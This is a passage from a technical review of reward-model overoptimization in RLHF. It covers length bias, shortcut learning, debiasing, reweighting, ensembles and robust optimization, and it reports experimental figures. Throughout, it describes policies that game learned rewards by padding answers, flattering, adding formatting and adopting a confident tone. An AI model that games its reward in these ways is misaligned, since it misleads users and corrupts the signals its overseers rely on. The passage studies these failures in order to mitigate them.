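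Gao and colleagues' second assumption, that distances add up, describes the method that did worst. In the method that did best, the policy returned to the supervised model after every round, so the distances didn't add up. Its gains must have come from better reward models, which changed the curve itself, whereas the formula holds a and b constant. The experiment still doesn't refute the formula, because the formula gives good results only if each round stops before it goes too far. Wolf and colleagues let each run continue well past the point where the first policy's gold score began to fall, and a policy is unlikely to recover easily after that. They recommend stopping early if engineers do not restart from the supervised model.

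Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that after a restart, the new policy has to relearn what the earlier one had learned, and that the supervised model limits which outputs it can easily reach. They suspect that the partial restart might match or beat the full restart with more rounds or a larger reward model, since the 160-million-parameter proxies narrowed the gap. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single processor, plus about 18 hours for the gold model's evaluations. The experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial products, so the plateau after three rounds may not apply to larger ones.

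### Why some overoptimization remains

Each new reward model is accurate mainly on responses from the previous policy, and further optimization moves the next policy away from those responses too. Wolf and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the distributions of the proxy's and the gold model's scores at each stage of training, after scaling both to the same mean and variance. The mismatch shrank as the new policy approached the one that had written the training data, then grew again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. This pattern fits the claims about drift and error, but the measure is indirect because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores and still disagree about every individual response. A small mismatch therefore doesn't establish that the proxy ranks responses correctly.

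Repeated retraining could in principle eventually stop changing the reward model. Wolf and colleagues take this idea from performative prediction, a theory of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if engineers can train a policy against it, collect comparisons on that policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and get the same reward model back. Such a reward model would be as accurate as possible on the responses of the policy trained against it.

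Perdomo and colleagues, who developed the theory, proved that repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. The guarantee for DAgger also assumes strong convexity. Wolf and colleagues point out that the condition on the data generally fails in RLHF, because a slightly different reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy.

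In the optimal penalized policy, raising one response's score by δ multiplies its weight by exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.05, the weight rises by a factor of 1.6 when β = 0.1 and by a factor of 148 when β = 0.01. A stronger KL penalty (a larger β) therefore makes the policy's responses less sensitive to small changes in the reward model, which makes repeated retraining more likely to settle. The penalty can help retraining in this way even in a setting where it would only stop training early if used alone.

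## Is length bias a result of distribution shift?

Length bias is only partly a result of distribution shift. Reward models can overrate long answers even in their own training data, and training the policy then makes such answers more common. Researchers often emphasize the shift more. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that superficial features correlated with quality dominate the score once the policy has drifted. Whether that shift explains length bias depends on what the reward model learned about length from ordinary answers.

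### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to classify by position, which also works on new images made the same way. When the shapes appear in other positions, its accuracy drops to chance.

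Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule fails on new data from the training distribution. A shortcut works on that data but fails on data from a different distribution, and the intended rule works on both. The position rule makes no mistakes on the training images, so more images of the same kind would never correct it. It fails only when the distribution shifts.

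Length is usually a cruder predictor in preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three datasets. A reward model that relied on length alone would therefore be wrong on 37% to 44% of its training pairs. It could still rely on length if the better rule is harder to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

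### Three explanations for longer answers

According to the extrapolation explanation, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with length, quality does rise with length over the range in the training data, but the policy then goes beyond this range. According to the spurious-correlate explanation, long answers tend to be more informative, and the reward model learns to score length instead of information. According to the rater-preference explanation, people choose the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. The reward model then predicts its labels correctly, and the bias can be explained without distribution shift.

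Suppose the training answers run from 50 to 250 words, and the reward model gives one point per 100 words. An 800-word answer gets 8 points for its length and a 250-word answer gets 2.5, so if the two are otherwise equal, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the longer one 99.6% of the time. Under all three explanations, reinforcement learning takes the policy to 800 words. They differ on what people value and on what else the reward model has learned:

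- Extrapolation: people give one point per useful fact and one point per 100 words of explanation, but nothing for words beyond 250. The reward model also scores facts correctly, but it keeps adding points for length.
- Spurious correlate: people give points only for facts. Training answers contain about one fact per 100 words, and the reward model scores length alone.
- Rater preference: people give one point per fact and one point per 100 words at any length, and so does the reward model. A careful reader would benefit only from the facts.

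The table shows how often people would choose the first answer in each pair, followed by the reward model's prediction.

| Pair of answers | Extrapolation | Spurious correlate | Rater preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words each, 3 facts against 1 | 88%, 88% | 88%, 50% | 88%, 88% |
| 800 words each, 3 facts against 1 | 88%, 88% | 88%, 50% | 88%, 88% |
| 250 words against 50, 2 facts each | 88%, 88% | 50%, 88% | 88%, 88% |
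| 800 words against 250, 2 facts each | 50%, 99.6% | 50%, 99.6% | 99.6%, 99.6% |

Comparing answers of the same length cancels any reward for length, so it shows whether a reward model has learned length instead of facts, even at ordinary lengths. It doesn't show whether the model favors long answers because it extrapolates beyond its training data or because raters prefer them. Testing that requires asking people to compare an 800-word answer with a 250-word one that contains the same facts.

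The explanations also call for different remedies. If the problem is extrapolation, new comparisons that include 800-word answers would correct the reward model. If length is a spurious correlate of quality, comparisons from the starting policy already contain the evidence needed to correct the model, provided they include some padded answers. If raters prefer length, new comparisons would only confirm the error. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make this point about repeated data collection, which they say works only if human ratings are good enough and their biases can be controlled.

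### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with long answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains conversations with pairs of replies, both written by a language model that was prompted to make one better and the other worse.

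To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward within each group before and after PPO. The weighted average of these differences is the reward gain at equal length. They also trained policies without a reward model, using 1 − |L/T − 1| as the reward, where L is the answer's length and T is a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens for the three datasets. A panel of language models imitating human judges then compared each policy with its starting model.

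| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The estimates for WebGPT and Stack are less certain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share of the gain that did not come from length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO.

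The spurious-correlate explanation predicts a small gain at equal length, because a reward model that scores only length doesn't reward other improvements. The same result could also arise if the reward model scores facts correctly but adding words is easier for the policy than adding facts.

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward, but not necessarily because the judges liked longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policy won only 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. If so, among the answers the starting model is likely to write, longer ones do tend to be more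 informative.

Extrapolation plays only a limited role in these experiments. On average, PPO's answers were about a third longer than the training answers on WebGPT (169 tokens) and about a tenth longer on Stack (236 tokens). On RLCD they were twice as long. But generation stopped at about 256 tokens, so the experiments couldn't show what a policy would do at 800 words.

Singhal and colleagues also found length bias on the reward model's own training pairs. They recorded the score difference for each pair over several passes through the data, and most differences stayed near zero. When the reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. No policy had yet been trained against the reward model, so policy drift can't explain these errors.

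Two further results show that lengthening depends on what the comparisons favor. DPO, which trains only on the recorded pairs, also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. And when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO didn't lengthen the answers.

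Extrapolation is more plausible when answers become much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and length kept rising throughout training. A reward model with few 2,000-token answers in its training data would have to extrapolate to score them, but its scores would not necessarily be too high. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, warns that scores for unusually long steps can become unstable or saturate. A saturated score would stop rewarding extra length.

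### Do raters simply prefer longer answers?

Chen and colleagues attribute length bias largely to human raters. In their test data, drawn from the OpenAssistant conversations, raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model predicted the preference correctly in 86.8% of those pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer.

A reward model could show this difference even if it matched people's preferences exactly, so the difference doesn't prove that the model overrates length. If people chose the longer answer two thirds of the time, whatever it contained, the best prediction would always be the longer answer. That prediction would be right on every pair in the first group, where people chose the longer answer, and wrong on every pair in the second.

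When Chen and colleagues removed length from the score, overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although the new score was almost uncorrelated with length. If the raters had strongly preferred length for its own sake, the new score should have predicted their choices noticeably worse.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this more directly by holding the content roughly fixed. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrote them again to remove the exaggeration, giving matched pairs. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the features, the correlation between exaggeration and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. Reward models and people disagreed substantially on length, among other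 features.

This favors the spurious-correlate explanation over rater preference. The people in the study hadn't labeled the reward models' training data, but length correlated with their choices about as strongly as with the original labelers' choices. Extrapolation may still contribute to the disagreement, because answers rewritten to exaggerate a feature are probably rare in the training data, even if no policy wrote them.

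### Removing length from the reward

A KL penalty does not reliably reduce length. Singhal and colleagues found that tripling the penalty cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT but only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and lengthened it from 94 to 97 on RLCD. In all three cases, judges preferred answers from ordinary PPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward, or omitting long answers from the updates, often kept the reward from rising at all.

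Changing the reward model's data had more effect. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203), and the judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. That is close to the 50% in the spurious-correlate column, though the smaller dataset may also have lowered accuracy. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between length and reward.

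ODIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to people's choices. Additional loss terms encourage the length output to correlate with the number of tokens, discourage the quality output from doing so, and keep the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output.

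To test ODIN, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted the win score from a GPT-4 judge against average length. Comparing policies at the same length controls for the judge's own bias toward long answers, which some open models had exploited to climb a public leaderboard. At every average length from 210 tokens up, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when those policies also used length penalties and clipped rewards. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers when they compared policies matched for length. Matching lengths prevents a policy from winning by padding, but it also gives no credit to a policy that writes more because the question needs it.

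Another remedy is to add counterfactual data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate it, and kept the original preference. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their average score on a standard benchmark hardly changed. For length, the improvement was only 3.4 percentage points. Nobody judged the rewritten pairs, so the method relies on the assumption that exaggerating the feature can't make the rejected answer the better one. This is reasonable for padding but less so for lists, which can make an answer clearer.

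Debiasing can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer and a correct answer, both averaging about 170 to 180 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model favored padding, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, penalized it and sometimes scored the short incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

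Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by editing the network's internal activations. They took the difference between the average activations for padded and concise answers as the direction that represents verbosity, and removed the component along that direction before the final layer calculated the score. Accuracy on the concise answers didn't fall.

Even a successful correction may fail after reinforcement learning because of distribution shift. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many methods estimate how much the score depends on length in a fixed set of responses, then subtract that amount. This removes the dependence in the fixed set, but some generally remains among the responses of a policy optimized against the new score. In the extrapolation example, a check on answers of 50 to 250 words would find no bias to remove, because people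 value length in that range as much as the reward model does. The 800-word answer would therefore still get its 8 points.

Penalizing length can also lead the policy to exploit another feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

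They also prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set can be used to distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to make this distinction. They recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery, as well as correctness.

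### Lists, emojis, flattery and confident tone

The evidence suggests that reward models favor lists because raters do. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of the training data and found that when only one answer in a pair had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the controlled pairs for list formatting, the lowest rate of the five features. Counterfactual training raised the disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%.

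Jargon looks more like a spurious correlate. When one answer in a pair had jargon and the other didn't, people chose the one with jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the controlled pairs. The reward models had apparently turned a weak pattern in the labels into a strong one in their scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which alignment training easily amplified preferences for emojis and other formatting. Amplification alone doesn't show whether raters liked emojis or the emojis just tended to appear in better answers.

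The evidence on flattery is mixed. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, as expected if the bias came from rater preference. But they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs, so they hadn't learned when people accept flattery. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and rater preference can't explain that gap.

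Reward models make errors that favor a confident tone even without any policy training. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at preferring them to wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. Policy drift therefore can't be the cause, but a spurious correlate or a rater preference could be, because people didn't judge the same pairs. The models may also have been extrapolating, since the hedged answers followed a fixed template.

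Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how formatting spreads once a reward model favors it. They edited eight copies of a reward model to give higher or lower scores to headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They sampled responses from six policies and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score, then trained each policy for 200 more steps against each copy. With two of the copies, up to half of the responses ran to the length limit, though neither edit targeted length. For the other six copies, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecasts were consistent across policies, and it explained 82% of their size.

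Formatting therefore spreads largely because the current policy already writes some responses with more of it and the reward model scores those higher, so unfamiliar responses aren't required. The effect on quality was harder to predict. Over the first 30 steps, the same calculation predicted well which edits would most widen the gap between the proxy reward and the scores of stronger judges (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by step 200 its ranking had reversed. The ranking did hold up for real upgrades of the reward model. In exploratory analyses, the reversal tracked how much farther the policies had moved, so drift may matter more for how much harm a favored feature eventually does than for whether it spreads.

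## Can a reward model be made reliable under the shift without new human labels?

On present evidence, a reward model can be made only partly reliable under the shift without new human labels. Several methods train better policies from the same human comparisons, but most of their experiments don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the new policy's responses. That measurement is also needed to use these methods as a test of the distribution-shift explanation. If unfamiliar responses cause the reward model's errors, techniques designed for distribution shift should reduce overoptimization by reducing those errors.

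### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting, one of the remedies for distributional shift in the 2016 agenda, to the reward model. Once training has changed the policy from π₀ to π, they refit the reward model on the original comparisons and give a pair of responses A and B the weight

w = [π(A) / π₀(A)] × [π(B) / π₀(B)].

Under the covariate-shift assumption, the human choice cancels out of the formula. Averaged over many pairs from π₀, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs from π.

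Reweighting adds no information about any response. It changes which pairs the reward model fits well when it can't fit them all, so with plenty of data it helps a misspecified model and makes no difference to a well-specified one. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the refitted model approaches the best one for π as the data grow. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on pairs from π exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

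4W·R + W·C·√(2 ln(2/δ) / N),

where N is the number of comparisons, W the largest weight and C the largest loss on any one pair. R measures how flexible the family of reward models is, and it shrinks as N grows. Because w is a product of two ratios, a pair counts a hundred times if each of its responses has become ten times as likely. The second term grows in proportion to W but falls only with √N, so a largest weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 for that term to stay the same.

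In theory the reward model needs refitting after every policy update, but that would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses, refit the reward model with weights, and continue training against the new model. Each time they switch reward models, they also start measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and reset the value network, which PPO uses to predict reward.

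An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled about 278,000 pairs and later judged how often each policy's response beat the one in the dataset.

| Task and policy | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO throughout) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
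| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points. A run that used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeler and judge also improved, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes on Pythia 1B, compared with 549 for PPO.

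### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The theory concerns the weights, but in the language-model experiments the weights were almost equal. Raw weights would have varied too much, so Ackermann and colleagues replaced each weight w with w / (0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and raised the result to the power 0.001. Since 10^0.001 is about 1.0023, no pair could count more than 1.0023 times as much as a pair whose probability hadn't changed.

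Weights can fall further below 1, but only slowly. A pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. A pair of 50-token summaries would reach a weight of 0.9 only if the policy had become almost three times less likely, on average, to write each of their tokens.

In the earlier three-response example, about 0.2% of pairs compare the harmful response with a different one. Exact weights for the policy at β = 0.25 would raise that share to about 20%, while the flattened weights would leave it at 0.2%.

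Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately, using Pythia 1B, the summarization task and one seed.

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the value network reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, which is 88% of the full method's gain at two stages and 65% of its gain at three. The remaining 1.1 points at two stages, or 4.2 at three, include the effects of resetting the value network and refitting the reward model as well as the effect of the weights.

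The experiment lacks a control in which the reward model is refitted with equal weights. Refitting on the same data can change a network's individual errors, for instance because the examples arrive in a different order. A policy that has learned to exploit the old model's errors may then lose some of that advantage under the new one. Without the control, the experiment can't separate this effect from the correction for distribution shift.

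Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret with one seed. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues removed the cap on w and tried exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% respectively, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights were responsible for the gain, a thirtyfold increase in the exponent should probably have produced some trend in the win rates.

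Refitting the reward model more often should help it keep up with the changing policy, yet the policies did better when the researchers refitted it less often. They suspect that the value network, which restarts from scratch each time, gives poor estimates early in each stage. This is plausible, but it would mean that the resets hurt the policies more than following the shift closely helped them.

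Most of the improvement came from moving the reference, which is hard to reconcile with the distribution-shift explanation. Moving the reference weakens the penalty on total drift, so the policy could move further from the reward model's training data while the reward model stayed the same. If drift had already made the scores unreliable, quality should have fallen. PPO's penalty was probably too strong at the start, since weakening it from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the gold score, although no fixed penalty matched the full method.

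The evidence for the weights themselves comes mainly from the earlier toy problem, which used the raw weights with a four-unit reward model. The refitted models were more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. Reweighting can thus correct a badly misspecified reward model when the two policies overlap enough, but the language-model experiments hardly tested reweighting.

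### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach is to estimate where the reward model is unreliable and lower the scores there. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

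- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, called uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0, and all give a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.2, because one model gives it 4.0. The second has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.9, and also the higher uncertainty-weighted score when λ = 0.5, 1.2 to 0.88.

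The setup followed Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main runs, 44-million-parameter proxies. Under best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were deliberately reversed. Neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization in either case, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy.

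PPO was harder to control. The pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then performed significantly worse.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With clean labels, the variance of their scores almost tripled when the policy maximized the mean. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when it maximized the uncertainty-weighted score. This is some of the more direct evidence that optimization takes a policy to responses the reward model scores unreliably. But unfamiliar responses don't account for all of the growth, because maximizing a mean also favors any response that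 one model happens to overrate.

The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that ensembles correct more than the errors caused by distribution shift. Wrong labels also cause errors on ordinary responses, and combining several models reduces the errors they don't share. An ensemble may therefore help by correcting errors the reward model already made before the policy moved.

### Errors that all the members share

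Agreement between reward models shows that a score is accurate only if the models' errors are independent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles outperformed single reward models, but some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors. They also found that a policy optimized against one reward model might not improve when scored by another trained on the same data. The preference comparisons in that data evidently did not determine how the optimized responses should be scored.

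Shared errors limit how much an ensemble can help. Suppose each model's error has variance σ², half from a part that all the models share and half from a part independent for each model. Averaging five models leaves the shared variance at 0.5σ² and reduces the independent variance to 0.1σ², for a total of 0.6σ². In the earlier case of equally good responses and normal errors, the rise in the average error is proportional to this variance, so five models would reduce the rise by 40%, and no number of models could reduce it by more than half.

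Pessimistic scores have the same weakness. If all five models give the harmful response in the three-response example a score of 2.0, the lowest score is 2.0 and the variance is zero, so neither kind of pessimism lowers the score. A realistic case is length, since models trained on the same comparisons can all learn that longer answers tend to win.

How much the members share depends on how engineers make them differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members had different random seeds in pretraining generalized better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute because it reuses one pretrained network. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another way of combining reward models, surveys ensembles that need even less compute. Some put several output layers on a shared network, and others give each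 member a small set of additional trained parameters, known as LoRA. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles, whose members share less, were more effective against reward hacking.

Results for ensembles also vary between studies. In the Wasserstein paper by Wang and colleagues, the highest gold reward was 1.20 for PPO with a single reward model, 0.94 with an ensemble's mean score, and 1.00 with its uncertainty-weighted score. These figures are peaks, whereas Coste and colleagues compared final scores after a fixed amount of optimization. An ensemble can reduce the drop in gold reward after the peak without raising the peak itself, which would help engineers who can't tell when to stop optimizing.

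### Adapting the reward model to unlabeled responses

A reward model can also learn from the policy's new responses if the labels don't come from people. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind by Lang, Huang and Li. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and a separate model groups those that imply one another. If the largest group has at least four members, the method labels one of them as better than a response from outside the group, and the reward model trains on these synthetic comparisons.

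This method matches the training data to the current policy, which the distribution-shift explanation implies should help, but it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. On summaries it reached 57.1% with Pythia 1B and 72.8% with Qwen, compared with 62.9% and 80.5% for PPO. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation, and for summaries they trained it on fewer samples than PPO. Still, the result suggests that training on the right responses helps little if the labels are poor, as they can be here because the answer a policy gives most often isn't necessarily its best.

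*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the activations the policy computes while processing a response. A small added module combines them with the reward model's own representation, and the influence of the hidden states grows over training. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and updates only the new module and the final scoring layer. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores within a group of responses.

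R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. On summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the chat win rate to 25.4%, so the states carried useful information.

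The labels, however, come from the reward model's own scores. In the three-response example, R2M would pair the harmful response, which scores 2.0, with the mediocre one, which scores 0.6, and train the reward model to prefer the harmful response more strongly. Self-labeling can strengthen correct rankings, but it also strengthens wrong ones. When the researchers updated only the scoring layer on such pairs, without the hidden states, the summary win rate fell to 66.9%, well below plain RLOO.

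R2M kept about half of its gain on the chat benchmark (3.1 of 6.1 points) when trained without the preference loss, using only the term that widens the gaps between rewards. Wider gaps increase the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, and R2M's policies did move further from their starting point. This effect can't fully explain the gain, because R2M also improved policies trained with GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

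The paper reports that R2M raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The trained policy didn't write the responses in those pairs, so the improvement is evidence that the reward model is better in general, but not that it stays accurate as the policy changes.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which trains a reward model on labeled comparisons from a source domain, such as English posts, and unlabeled text from a target domain, such as Korean posts. The model has two outputs. One predicts preferences on the source data, and the other, called the critic, estimates how far apart the two domains are in the network's internal representation. The critic learns to tell the domains apart while the rest of the network learns to make them indistinguishable.

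The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the distributions don't overlap. Wu and Choudhury bound the target error by

source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses. The bound also needs people's preferences to change gradually, which isn't always true. One wrong digit can turn the better of two answers into the worse one while barely moving it in the network's representation.

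DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in transfer from clean text to noisy internet posts. It helped less when the target task was harder. For a model trained on short arguments and tested on long essays, it raised the rank correlation with the true ratings from 0.508 to 0.556, while a model trained on labeled essays reached 0.855.

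These are fixed domains, and Wu and Choudhury didn't adapt a reward model to a policy that was being trained against it. One could treat the policy's latest responses as the target domain, but that may work poorly. A network can ignore an answer's language and still judge its quality because the two are largely separate. Optimized responses, however, often differ from the old ones in exactly the features that make them worse, such as padding or needless apologies. A network that can't distinguish the two sets lacks the information it needs to penalize those features.

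### Hedging against a wrong reward

Robust optimization leaves the reward model unchanged and trains the policy to do acceptably under any reward close to the learned one. For one prompt, Wang and colleagues consider every set of scores whose total absolute difference from the learned scores is at most δ. The standard robust method chooses the policy whose value is highest under the worst of these rewards. For a policy that gives response i the probability π_i, that worst value is

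Σ π_i r_i − δ × max π_i,

because the most damaging change lowers the score of the policy's most common response by the full δ.

Wang and colleagues minimize the worst regret instead, measured against the best policy under the same reward. Raising the score of response i by δ improves the policy that always gives i by δ, but improves the current policy by only δπ_i. The worst regret is therefore

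δ + max (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i.

Minimizing the objective moves probability toward high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. A small δ keeps the policy close to the highest-scoring response, and a very large δ spreads probability evenly over all responses.

The regret method is provably at least as good as the standard method if the learned reward ranks all the responses correctly, even if the scores are wrong. The three-response example violates this condition. At δ = 5, the regret method gives the good response 28% of the time, the mediocre one 22% and the harmful one 50%, for a true value of 0.43. The standard method gives each a third of the time, for a true value of 0.53. Both values are below the reference policy's 0.75 because this version of the theory assumes every score is equally uncertain, regardless of how often each response appeared in the training data.

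The practical algorithm works with small groups of sampled responses. It adds a bonus to the reward of high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives. To account for the policy's drift, it increases δ in proportion to the KL divergence from the starting policy. The paper justifies this increase with an inequality closely related to the KL bound on the average error, and reports that letting δ grow improved the results.

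In experiments with a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy, averaged over five seeds, the regret method's gold reward peaked at 1.43. PPO peaked at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27, while the standard robust method got no higher than 0.79. The regret method's large lead suggests that the proxy's ranking remained informative, since that is the condition under which its advantage is proven. Before training, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs.

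The regret method still overoptimized. At its best point, the proxy reward was 2.53 and the gold reward 1.43, a gap only slightly smaller than PPO's. A simpler version peaked at 1.17, below PPO. The method also needs some outside judgment of quality. Wang and colleagues set the initial δ by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a small sample, and tuned the other settings against a stronger reward model. In a real application, people would probably have to provide those judgments.

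### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

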